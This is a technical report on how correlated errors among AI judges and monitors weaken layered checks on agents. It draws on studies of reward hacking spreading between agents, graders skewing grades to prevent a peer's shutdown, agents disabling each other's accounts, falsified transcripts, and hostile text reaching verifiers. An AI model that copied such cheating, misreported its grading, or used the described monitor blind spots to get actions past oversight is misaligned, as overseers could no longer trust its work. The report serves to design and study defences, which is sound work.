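| Chatbot answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The majority vote scored 22 points lower on the main test than it would have if the judges' errors were independent, and 7 to 14 points lower on the others. It never clearly beat the best single judge, and giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time on the main test, compared with about 0.02% if errors had been independent.

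The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli identified that judge from the results. Qwen3-32B was best on the main test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, so a company that chose its judge using one test might not have had the best judge for the other. Some of the "errors" may also be reasonable readings of sentences on which people disagreed. But this can't fully explain the correlation, which was higher, at 0.44, on the chatbot test, where the questions had definite right answers.

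Using judges from different model families made little difference. The correlation was about 0.44 for the two same-family pairs and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel fell to 1.93 effective votes.

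### A panel that beat its best member

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a panel with a similar correlation. The study, done at Amazon, used 21 judges to check whether product descriptions supported statements such as "colour: silver". The judges were seven models from different developers, each run with three different prompts. The correlation was 0.53 between judges that used the same model and 0.34 between judges that used different ones. The average was 0.36, which made the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Even so, the majority was right on 95.2% of products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

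The scoring favoured the panel. For 89% of the products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original label as correct because the majority agreed with it. An expert checked 400 of these labels and found 12 wrong. Errors at that rate would shrink the panel's three-point lead but probably not erase it.

A panel with only two or three effective votes can therefore still beat its best member. The formula describes how much the judges' errors overlap, and a majority vote can correct the errors that don't. The panel does worse when several weaker judges outvote a much stronger one, as may have happened in Kohli's second test. The payments verifier compares an invoice with a supplier's record, which looks more like Amazon's task than like interpreting ambiguous sentences.

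The Amazon correlations also give a rough estimate of how much it helps to use a different model for the second checker. In the earlier example, two checkers each miss 20% of 10 compromised actions a day. With a correlation of 0.53, as for one model with two prompts, about 1.2 actions a day would get past both. With the 0.34 for different models, about 0.9 would, and with independent checkers, 0.4 would. On these figures, switching to a different model removes only about a third of the extra misses that shared errors cause.

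Using a different kind of judge may not remove shared mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of judge, "decision models", on scoring work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors that one decision model made. Possible causes include criteria that left conventions unstated and judges that read the criteria too literally. Two checkers that share only a vague payment policy could both make mistakes because of it.

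### Preference for the same family

A judge can also favour its own family because of how an answer is written. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured this in September with models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. A judge from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts and saw each pair in both orders. No judge rated its own answers.

Awuni and colleagues measured judges' favouritism towards their own model family by testing whether each family's answers did better with that family's judge than with the other three judges. All four families showed a preference, from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and allowing for human ratings of the answers' quality barely changed the effect. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others is less reliable, because a judge may prefer its own family's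 answers for being better. By that comparison, Qwen seemed heavily biased and Yi not at all.

Much of the preference seems to come from familiarity. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. A company that must use a checker from the agent's own family could therefore hide the agent's prose and show only the proposed action, as Anthropic does in auto mode. A proposed action, such as a payment's account number and amount, leaves little room for a familiar writing style.

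### How much agreement to expect by chance

Two checkers' mistakes can be correlated even if the checkers share no quirks, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose two checkers catch every crude attack, and each independently misses 40% of the polished ones. If half of all attacks are polished, each checker misses 20% of all attacks. Both miss the same attack in 16% of polished cases, or 8% of all cases, which gives a correlation (r) of 0.25 between their mistakes.

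The choice of baseline can therefore make models look more alike than they are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. But an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have a correlation of 1, though all they would share is ignorance. (Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, so the models may still be unusually similar.)

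Jo, Garg and Raghavan make this objection to the studies by Kim et al. and Goel et al. in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026). Garg also worked on the Kim study. They reanalysed the leaderboard data with a method from educational testing, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability, then predicts how often models should agree if nothing else connects them. On HELM, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less often than predicted.

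This doesn't show that the models are independent, because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same weakness, the questions that expose it look hard, and the method attributes the shared errors to difficulty. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common but seemed almost uncorrelated until the researchers added models from other developers. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

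They conclude that the HELM data are not enough to tell whether the models share blind spots. The HuggingFace data, which cover a wider range of developers, give clearer evidence that some models do. The HuggingFace models formed groups that matched their developers more closely than their strengths.

Kohli did allow for difficulty, but measured it by how much the human annotators disagreed. On that measure, difficulty explained only 7% of the 22-point gap on the main test, or 14% with a finer grouping. The measure is weak because a sentence pair can be easy for people and hard for every language model. Such a pair could count as a difficult question or a shared blind spot, depending partly on how those terms are defined.

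A company can ignore the dispute when it estimates how many attacks will get through, because that number depends on the raw correlation. Knight and Leveson likewise tested for independence by counting shared failures, regardless of cause. But the cause matters when the company chooses a remedy. If checkers miss a forged invoice because nobody could recognise it from the email alone, another model reading the same email won't help, but checking the supplier's record would. If they miss it because their developers trained them in similar ways, a model with different training might catch it. The more shared failures are due to difficulty, the stronger the case for using a different source of evidence rather than a mixed panel of models.

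### From test answers to compromised agents

These studies measured answers, programs and judgements about text. None tested whether different models miss the same compromised agents, so the exact correlations probably don't carry over. Kohli's correlation of 0.391 combines every kind of error, but the payments company needs separate figures for misses and false alarms, since two checkers could share most of their misses but few of their false alarms, or the reverse. Measurements closer to the company's problem also vary widely. Gosmar and Dahl's text patterns had a correlation of about 0.26 with the Gemma model, while the correlation between Ghafouri's rules and panel was near zero.

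The general pattern is more likely to carry over. Models made the same errors far more often than chance would predict in programming, exam questions and checks of product data, and in two of the studies, using a different model reduced the overlap more than using a different prompt. Specialist instructions mattered nearly as much as different models in the mixed panel for infrastructure changes, but those instructions told each checker to look for something different, while the prompts in the two studies posed the same task in different ways.

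The correlation could be higher for real attacks, for two reasons. Attackers will tend to reuse whatever works against common checkers, whereas nobody chose the test questions to fool the models. Current models are also much stronger than most of those tested. If Goel and colleagues are right that mistakes become more similar as capability increases, today's models may share more errors, though Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest the opposite.

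Better checkers would miss fewer attacks, but correlation between their misses would then increase the share that gets past both by a larger factor. In the earlier example, where each checker missed 20% of attacks, a correlation of 0.5 tripled that share. If each checker missed 2%, the same correlation would let about 1% of attacks past both, roughly 25 times the 0.04% expected if their misses were independent.

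A company can estimate how correlated two of its checkers' mistakes are by running both on the same planted attacks and counting how many both miss. If each checker misses 20% of 200 attacks, about 8 attacks would get past both if their mistakes were independent, and about 20 if their mistakes were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges.

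## What further checks add when errors are shared

A company whose two checkers miss many of the same attacks could add more checks in series, so that an action goes ahead only if every check passes it. An extra check cannot increase the number of compromised actions that get through, but how many it stops depends on which ones the earlier checks missed.

### How independent checks multiply the odds

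Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, works out what happens when the checks' errors are independent. The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the number of legitimate actions for each compromised one. Suppose 100 legitimate and 100 compromised actions reach a check that passes all the legitimate ones and 30% of the compromised ones. It lets through 100 and 30, so the odds rise from 1 to about 3.3. In general:

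odds after = odds before × (share of legitimate actions passed / share of compromised actions passed)

If the errors are independent, a second check of the same quality passes the same shares of the remaining compromised and uncompromised actions as the first did, so it again multiplies the odds that a passed action is uncompromised by 3.3. After six such checks, fewer than one in 1,000 passed actions would be compromised, and after twelve, fewer than one in a million.

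A check helps only if its factor is above 1. If it passes legitimate and compromised actions equally often, the factor is 1 and the check adds nothing. If the factor is below 1, the check passes compromised actions more often than legitimate ones, and the company would do better to reverse the check's verdicts.

### Why later checks catch less

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, a July 2026 paper by Jiangang Han, extends this to checks that share errors. In Han's model, each compromised action has its own chance of passing a check undetected. The actions that pass the early checks tend to be the ones with a high chance, so they will probably pass the later checks too.

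For example, suppose 50 crude forgeries each have a 10% chance of passing any one check, and 50 polished ones each have a 50% chance. The first check passes about 5 crude forgeries and 25 polished ones, or 30% of the 100. Most of those 30 are polished, so a second check of the same quality passes about 13 of them, or 43%.

Han describes the spread of these chances with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its shape depends on two numbers, a and b, which follow from the average miss rate m and the correlation r between two verdicts on the same compromised action:

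a = m(1/r − 1) and b = (1 − m)(1/r − 1)

A compromised action that has passed j checks has probability (a + j) / (a + b + j) of passing the next one. With m and r both at 0.3, a is 0.7 and a + b is 2.33. The first check misses 30% of compromised actions (0.7/2.33), the second misses 51% of those that reach it (1.7/3.33), and the third misses 62% of those that reach it (2.7/4.33). Multiplying these percentages gives the share that passes all three checks.

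The table assumes equal numbers of legitimate and compromised actions at the start, and no false alarms.

| Number of checks | Compromised actions reaching the last check that it passes | Compromised actions that pass every check | Compromised share of all actions passed | The same share if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 51% | 15.3% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
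| 3 | 62% | 9.5% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 74% | 4.9% | 4.7% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 86% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.0006% |

The two-checker formula given at the start also produces the 15.3% for two checks. The difference from independence is modest with two checks, but it grows quickly as checks are added. If the payments agent takes 10 compromised actions a day, ten independent checks would let one through about every 46 years, while ten checks with a correlation of 0.3 would let one through every five or six days.

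Independent checks reduce misses exponentially, because each check catches the same share of the compromises that earlier checks missed. In Han's model, misses fall only as a power of the number of checks. With these numbers, doubling the number of checks in an already long series removes about two thirds of the remaining misses.

Reducing the correlation can therefore help more than adding checks. Five checks with a correlation of 0.1 would miss 1.2% of compromised actions, compared with 1.8% for ten checks with a correlation of 0.3. For this reason, Han recommends changing the model family or the source of evidence once the correlation is large.

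### The ceiling set by a blind spot

In the calculation so far, every compromised action has some chance of being caught, so enough checks would catch nearly all of them. But if 5% of compromised actions fall in a blind spot and pass every check, at least 5% will get through no matter how many checks are added.

With 100 legitimate and 100 compromised actions at the start, the best possible result is to pass 100 legitimate actions and 5 compromised ones. Reliability, the share of passed actions that are legitimate, therefore can't exceed 100/105, or about 95.2%. More generally, if a share w of compromised actions always passes and a share p of all actions is legitimate at the start:

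maximum reliability = p / (p + (1 − p)w)

Passing every check in the series can improve the odds that an agent is uncompromised by at most a factor of 1/w, where w is the size of the shared blind spot. For a 5% blind spot, the limit is a factor of 20. Three independent checks that each miss 30% of compromises would improve the odds by more, a factor of about 37.

The payments agent has a much lower rate of compromise, with only 10 of its 1,000 daily actions compromised. With the same blind spot, its reliability could reach at most 99.95%, which still means one fraudulent payment every two days.

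### When another check does harm

False alarms also accumulate when checks run in series, and Han shows that they can even make the passed actions less reliable. In one example, a check passes on average 67% of legitimate actions and 30% of compromised ones. Its factor, the ratio of these two rates, is 2.2, so if the checks were independent, adding more would always make the passed actions more reliable.

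But legitimate actions vary too, and in this example few of them pass nearly every time. At the sixth check, about 76% of the remaining legitimate actions pass, compared with about 78% of the remaining compromised ones, so passing it slightly lowers the odds that an action is legitimate. Reliability peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after twenty, when it would be almost 100% if the checks were independent.

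A company would probably stop adding checks long before the peak, since five of these checks would already block 82% of its legitimate actions. The more practical problem is that each extra check catches less additional fraud than the one before it, while adding about the same number of false alarms.

Suppose each check flags 3% of legitimate payments, independently of the others, and misses compromised ones as in the table. The first check catches 7 compromised payments a day and raises about 30 false alarms, or roughly 4 for each fraud. The fifth catches one more fraud every six days and still adds about 26 false alarms a day, or more than 150 for each fraud. (The cost would be lower if the checks tended to flag the same legitimate payments.)

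Some checkers raise far more false alarms than that. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve language models reviewed chip designs and missed only 28 of 504 real bugs, but rejected about 22% of correct designs. If every design had to pass five such reviewers, and their false rejections were independent, together they would reject 71% of correct designs.

Replacing a check with a stronger one can have the same drawback. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had verifiers judge a small model's answers to hard maths problems. GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while two stronger verifiers accepted between 5% and 9%. But GPT-4.1, one of the stronger two, rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so some of the answers it rejected were correct.

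### Estimating the correlation from two verdicts

To estimate r for its own checker, a company can collect actions it knows to be compromised and run the check twice on each. Rearranging the two-checker formula then gives:

r = (share passed both times − m²) / (m(1 − m))

Suppose 200 compromised actions are each checked twice, and 31 pass both times, 58 pass once and 111 never pass. That makes 120 misses in 400 verdicts, so the miss rate m is 0.3. The share that passes both times is 0.155, so the correlation r is (0.155 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.31.

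The two verdicts must come from separate runs in which the model's answer can vary. Repeating a deterministic check adds no information, because the second verdict always matches the first (a correlation of 1).

*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) applies the same algebra to repeated votes by one model. Two answers per question are enough to estimate the average accuracy and the correlation, but the effect of many more votes remains uncertain. For a model that is right half the time, with a correlation of 0.3, the possible accuracy of a majority vote spans 10.5 percentage points with three votes and 70 points with an unlimited number.

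For checks in series, too, the average miss rate and the correlation don't determine how many compromised actions get through. When both are 0.3, 1.8% of compromised actions pass ten checks under the curve behind the table. Both are also 0.3 if 11.4% of compromised actions always pass and the rest have a 21% chance of passing each check, but then 11.4% would pass all ten, more than six times as many. The same is true if about 41% never pass and the rest have a 51% chance at each check, and then only 0.07% would pass all ten.

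Running more checks on each action helps distinguish errors that always pass from errors that nearly always pass, but it takes many checks. Han simulated two sets of errors, one in which 10% always passed and one in which the same 10% passed each check 97% of the time. The two sets looked nearly identical after five checks per error, and telling them apart took around 50. The distinction hardly matters for a company planning to run ten checks, because an action with a 97% chance of passing each check would pass all ten about 74% of the time.

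Han's own tests used only synthetic data. With a true correlation of 0.30, two verdicts per case gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave almost exact estimates. A curve fitted to eight verdicts per case predicted 95.4% reliability after five checks, and the true figure was 95.3%. But the simulated errors followed the kind of curve that the method assumes, so the tests support the arithmetic of the estimates but don't show whether real checkers behave this way.

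### Why the test needs the agent's own mistakes

The test actions should come from the working agent itself, because a checker that is excellent at catching errors in general can still miss the kind this agent makes.

Rajput and colleagues found that the same checker accepted a much larger share of wrong answers from some agents than from others. GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers that a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters gave to school maths problems, but 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model in the same family. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports the same trend across 15 models that wrote answers and 15 that checked them. Weaker models made more surface errors, such as self-contradictions, which are easier to spot. A company that upgrades its payments agent should therefore repeat the test, even if the checker hasn't changed.

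Planted errors can also be too easy to catch. In *RTLReviewBench*, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones in the same designs. The real bugs came from language models and were in code that looked right, while the artificial ones typically changed a single visible symbol.

The gap was wider in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tested a system that turns questions into database queries and withholds answers it rates as unreliable. When the experiment planted errors in correct answers, the system's language-model checks withheld 70% to 90% of them. But the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers its model had produced itself, along with about a third to two fifths of the correct answers used for comparison. If those correct answers were typical, passing the system's checks multiplied the odds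 that an answer was correct by only about 1.07 to 1.18, barely better than no check.

Tsui's 64.5% can't fill in the miss rate in Han's model, although Han cites it as the share of self-generated errors that survive self-checking.

A company can't wait for its agent to be compromised often enough to provide a sample. It could instead run the agent in a copy of its payment system, feed it forged invoices and keep the fraudulent payments it drafts. It would also need a source of right answers other than the checker. In one of Rajput and colleagues' experiments, the verifier's verdicts implied an error rate of about 3% throughout, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

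Checking many attempts at one task is a poor substitute for checking many tasks. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined almost 25,000 groups of eight answers, where each group held one small model's attempts at a single maths problem. (GRPO is a training method that compares several answers to the same question.) When one rule-based verifier judged all eight answers, its errors had a correlation of 0.530. By the effective-votes formula used for panels of judges, the eight attempts carried as much information as 1.70 independent ones (8 / (1 + 7 × 0.530)).

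If the payments agent's errors were as closely related, 200 test actions from eight attempts at each of 25 invoices would provide about as much information as 42 unrelated cases. The number for payments could be higher or lower, because the correlation varied greatly with the form of the answer. It was near zero for answers with units and 0.685 for those with square roots. Some of the correlation may also reflect the difficulty of the problems, because Xin did not separate that from the verifier's weaknesses.

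### Checks that are not interchangeable

Han's model assumes that the checks are interchangeable, so a given compromised action is equally likely to fool any of them. This assumption fits repeated runs of one checker, or several checkers with the same blind spots, but not a language model check followed by a comparison of account numbers.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested real checks on 1,119 agent actions, 930 from the two earlier tests of AgentTrust and 189 others. Of these, 560 were dangerous enough to block. Claude Haiku and Claude Opus each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, counting a referral to a person as a catch. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time, or for 29 actions.

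Claude Sonnet then caught only 3 of those 29. It missed 17% of dangerous actions overall, but 90% of the ones the other two judges had both missed. This is the effect Han describes, but it was stronger here than Han's formula predicts. When the formula is fitted to the first two judges, a third judge like them should miss about 19 of the 29, but Sonnet missed 26. Sonnet was a weaker judge, which explains some of the difference, and a shared blind spot could explain the rest.

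Adding AgentTrust's fixed rules helped much more. They caught 22 of the 26 actions that all three Claude models had missed. GPT-5.5 caught 21, but it referred 8 of those to a person instead of blocking them. When Yang counted only outright blocks, all three Claude models missed 32 actions. The rules blocked 28 of these, and GPT-5.5 blocked 13.

These results make the rules look better than they are, as the earlier AgentTrust results did, because most of the actions are the same as in those results. Among the other 189 actions, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous ones. Yang also tested a collection of risky code snippets from another team. On those, the rules' errors overlapped much more with the models' errors, about midway between independence and complete overlap. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the rules.

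Improving one check does not always improve a series of checks. Yang added rules for cloud systems, which cut the share of dangerous actions that the rules missed from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the new rules stopped nothing that had got past any combination of three language models. On the 189 newer actions, all four models had already caught every additional dangerous action that the new rules caught.

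## How a compromise can reach the checker as well

The joint miss rate that a company measures with planted attacks holds only while both checkers work as they did in the test. With 10 compromised actions a day, two independent checkers that each miss 2% would let through one or two a year. If a single fault disabled both checkers for a week, all 70 of that week's compromised actions would get through.

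When a single cause makes both an agent and its checker fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. An attacker can cause one, but so can a routine software update. How to prevent it depends on what the two agents share.

### One model behind both agents

Copies of a model behave alike in many ways besides missing the same attacks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them named their line of work "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, context and surrounding software. A verifier that shares all three with the detector will mostly repeat the detector's judgment.

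Sharing a model also exposes both agents to the same update. A developer can change a hosted model while the customer's code stays the same. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication of experiments by Potter and colleagues, may provide an example. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. When the original researchers reran their unchanged set-up, their results also differed from those they had published. Nobody could establish the cause, because the model's weights are not public. If a company runs both agents on such a model, its old test results could stop being accurate for either of them.

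Companies that run their own models face a similar risk with the file that holds the weights, because altering it changes every agent that loads it. Comparing the file's cryptographic fingerprint with that of a trusted copy would reveal tampering, but not a fault in the original.

Using models from different developers blocks most of this. A cheaper option is to update one checker at a time and run seeded tests on the new version while the old one stays in use. The company then has to keep an older and possibly weaker model running for a while and repeat its tests at every update.

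### Instructions with the same gap

Checkers that share a prompt also share whatever it leaves out. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VStress*, simulated how shared causes of error affect a majority vote. They varied only the dependence between five simulated checkers' errors, keeping each checker wrong 35% of the time. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good cases passed and the share of bad cases caught, so guessing scores 50%. One vote scored 66.1%.

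| Cause of the shared errors | Strength of dependence | Five votes | Gain over one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77.1% | +11.0 points |
| Groups of similar cases | 0.25 | 74.3% | +8.2 points |
| Common prompt | 0.50 | 71.2% | +5.1 points |
| Drift over time | 0.75 | 68.4% | +2.3 points |
| Adversarially aligned errors | 0.90 | 64.9% | −1.3 points |

With a common prompt, the vote lost more than half of its benefit. But the strength of the dependence changes along with its cause, so the table can't show that a common prompt does more damage than, say, similar cases. The three middle scores also match, to four decimal places, those from a simpler simulation in which the votes shared one unspecified cause. So the vote seems to gain 5 points when the dependence is 0.50, whatever the cause.

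A majority vote among five checkers can be wrong more often than a single checker. If each checker is wrong on 35 of 100 cases, the five cast 175 wrong votes in total. Three wrong votes are enough to decide a case, so the majority could be wrong on as many as 58 cases. Five identical checkers would be wrong on 35, the same as one checker alone.

Hu, Hu and colleagues also tested real verifiers. Five calls to one verifier scored 72.2%, barely more than a single call's 71.9%, while five separately built verifiers scored 80.2%. These measurements deserve less weight than the simulation, because some of the paper's other figures for real verifiers are inconsistent. The paper reports that verifiers from different families disagreed on 43% of cases and had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.74, but no set of yes-or-no verdicts could produce both numbers.

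Rewording the verifier's prompt probably won't help much, since Nogueira and colleagues found that different prompts barely changed which tests a program failed. But in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, giving each checker its own hazards to look for made a large difference. So a different person should write the verifier's instructions, starting from a separate list of ways a payment can go wrong. The company must then keep two documents in line with its policy, and if it updates only one, legitimate payments will start to raise alarms.

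### Text that both agents read

If the verifier reads the same email as the working agent, hostile text in the email can reach the verifier too. The surest protection is to show the verifier only the payee, the amount and the account number, and let it rely on the company's own records for the rest. The verifier then has less context, as does auto mode's classifier, which sees neither the agent's prose nor the tool results.

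A filter keeps more of the context. Paul and Nandy put one at the boundary of every agent. It checked the format and length of each message and used a small classifier to look for text that reads like an instruction. On its own, the filter cut the success rate of attacks through documents and other tool results from 43% to 9.5%. The filter and signatures together slowed a 15-message workflow by 4.7%.

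The classifier had a false alarm rate of 2.3%. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, about 30% of workflows with 15 messages would contain at least one false alarm.

### Logs, memory and accounts within the agent's reach

A checker that works from a log depends on whoever writes the log. If the payments agent keeps its own log, it could record an approval that nobody gave, and the verifier would find nothing wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated through a shared software store, although the company had meant to isolate them from each other. It also reports that about 7% of the transcripts examined contained small falsifications.

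The remedy is to have a separate recorder log each action as it happens, as in Gupta's design, and to give the agent no permission to edit the log. This adds a step to every action and makes both agents depend on the recorder. If the recorder fails, the company must either stop paying suppliers or pay them without a record.

If the working agent and the verifier share a memory, a single false note, such as "new account confirmed by phone", could mislead both for months. Giving the verifier a separate memory prevents this, as does erasing its memory after each run. But the verifier then can't use what the working agent has correctly learned, and may question the same unusual but genuine supplier every month.

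Shared credentials can let one agent switch another off, even if neither is compromised. Anthropic gave three agents administrator rights on one machine and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language. The agents didn't know about each other at first, but they soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. Many disabled each other's accounts or kept shutting down each other's programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

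Those agents were rivals, unlike a worker and its checker. But a checker that keeps blocking payments also obstructs the payments agent's task, and if that agent has permission to disable the checker, the company is relying on the agent not to do so.

Paul and Nandy enforced each role's tool permissions at the gateway that handles all tool requests, because an agent can ignore a limit that exists only in its prompt. In their tests, no agent acted outside its role, and the limits added no delay at runtime. Their monitoring agent had read-only access to the messages, so an attacker who took it over could not use it to send orders to the other agents.

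A read-only monitor can't stop anything. Paul and Nandy's monitor ran alongside the traffic without delaying it, so a payment could go through before the monitor raised an alarm. A company using such a monitor would also need a responder with its own account to block actions, and someone would have to keep everyone's permissions up to date.

### Agents that copy each other

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other's ordinary work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with preregistered designs and predictions. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test demanded a wrong answer. They could honestly fail that test or report it as faulty, or they could cheat by writing code to get past it, which the instructions forbade.

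When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of this gap may come from the problems themselves, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat is more likely to tempt the next.

A later experiment avoided this difficulty by varying the number of cheats in the record. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. For GPT-4.1 the rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's went up less, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat in Vaid's tests, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

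The first cheats in a team often came from a shared prompt, which included the sentence that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When the record was empty, 30 of 68 agents cheated with that sentence in their instructions, and 4 of 68 cheated without it.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Every agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, cheating spread from 11% of agents to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. On the other problem, no agent copied the cheat.

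In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), a teammate's announcement had a smaller effect. When a scripted teammate said in the team chat that it had cheated, the cheating rate across seven models rose only from 62.9% to 66.2%. Two of the models cheated nearly every time with or without the announcement, and two never cheated. But DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 78.3% to 98.3%. Its rate fell to 45% when the teammate said instead that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why.

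Using a different model does not reliably prevent copying. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, showed agents the work of a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on tests during training. Depending on the number of examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro copied the cheat in 69% to 77% of its submissions and Claude Opus 4.7 in 52% to 85%. GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%. In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models copied and a Claude model didn't, so a company can't assume that any one developer's models are immune.

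Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat will spread. Suppose each agent looks at k earlier solutions that passed the tests. Let c be the chance that it produces a working cheat when exactly one of the k is a cheat, and s the chance that it passes the tests when none is. While cheats are rare, each round multiplies their share of the passing solutions by:

R = k × c / s

Cheating spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With five examples, a 10% chance of copying and an 80% success rate, R is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63, so cheating dies out. On harder tasks, where the agents succeed only 30% of the time, R is about 1.67 and cheating spreads, because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute it.

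A checker that filters solutions before other agents see them multiplies R by the share of cheats it passes and divides it by the share of honest solutions it passes. If it passes 20% of cheats and 90% of honest solutions, R falls from 1.67 to about 0.37. Even a mediocre checker can therefore stop the spread, as long as it works independently of the agents whose solutions it filters.

### Whether checkers are affected too

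Most of these agents wrote code. Agents assigned to check seem harder to influence. In one of Vaid's experiments, a reviewer running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model whose workers copied so readily, approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This supports the view that a model can judge well in a separate role. But Vaid did not test a reviewer that had first seen other reviewers accept a series of cheats, the situation that changed the workers' behaviour.

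The reviewer also protected the workers less than its record suggests. Of the 172 workers who saw the cheat afterwards, 59 cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. Hiding rejected work from other agents might prevent this, but Vaid leaves that for future research. Gosmar and Dahl's Sentinel posts its alerts in the common channel, which is roughly the reverse, and an alert that quoted the offending message would spread it further.

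Early warnings in the team chat reduced cheating. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the warning came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated.

One checker's verdict can influence another's. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues had separate verifiers review submitted code. The verifiers blocked most of the cheats, but even those that caught nearly every cheat rejected some genuine solutions. Most verifiers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the automatic tests. A payments verifier might similarly become more lenient if it can see that the detector raised no alarm. The company can hide the earlier result from the verifier, but then the verifier can't use whatever the first check got right.

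Discussion between checkers can also lead them to the wrong decision. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts held by individual agents favoured the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If only one checker has looked up the supplier's real account, the others could talk it out of a correct objection. Sealed votes would prevent that, but the checker with the decisive evidence also needs a veto, or the others will outvote it.

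A model may also not accurately report what it finds about another model. Potter and colleagues asked models to grade another agent's work when a low grade would lead to that agent's shutdown. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the test on five models and found that the graders skewed their results in the other agent's favour, more so if the two had worked well together. They did about the same for a human colleague who stood to lose their job. The cause is therefore apparently not loyalty among machines, but that makes little difference to a company that relies on the grades. The samples were large enough to confirm the direction of the effect but not its size.

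Ozer and colleagues tested whether agents would report a scripted teammate that said it had cheated. In their final reports, 29% of agents mentioned the cheating, or 31% if they expected an auditor to read the chat, which is not a reliable difference. The two Claude models reported the teammate in 87% to 97% of cases, and the other five models in 0% to 20%. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents had nothing to report because they never opened the message. Nobody had asked any of the agents to look for misconduct, so the low rates are weak evidence of how a verifier would behave if it were instructed to report it.

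The grading experiment is more worrying for a verifier, because grading was the model's assigned job. A company could avoid telling the verifier which detector it is testing, how the two have worked together, or what will happen if the detector fails. The verifier then can't consider the detector's track record or how much harm a wrong verdict would do. A fixed rule that compares the detector's answers with the known answers to seeded tests would not have this problem.

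Starting a new agent limits the influence of past work. On a new problem, 70% of Vaid's agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

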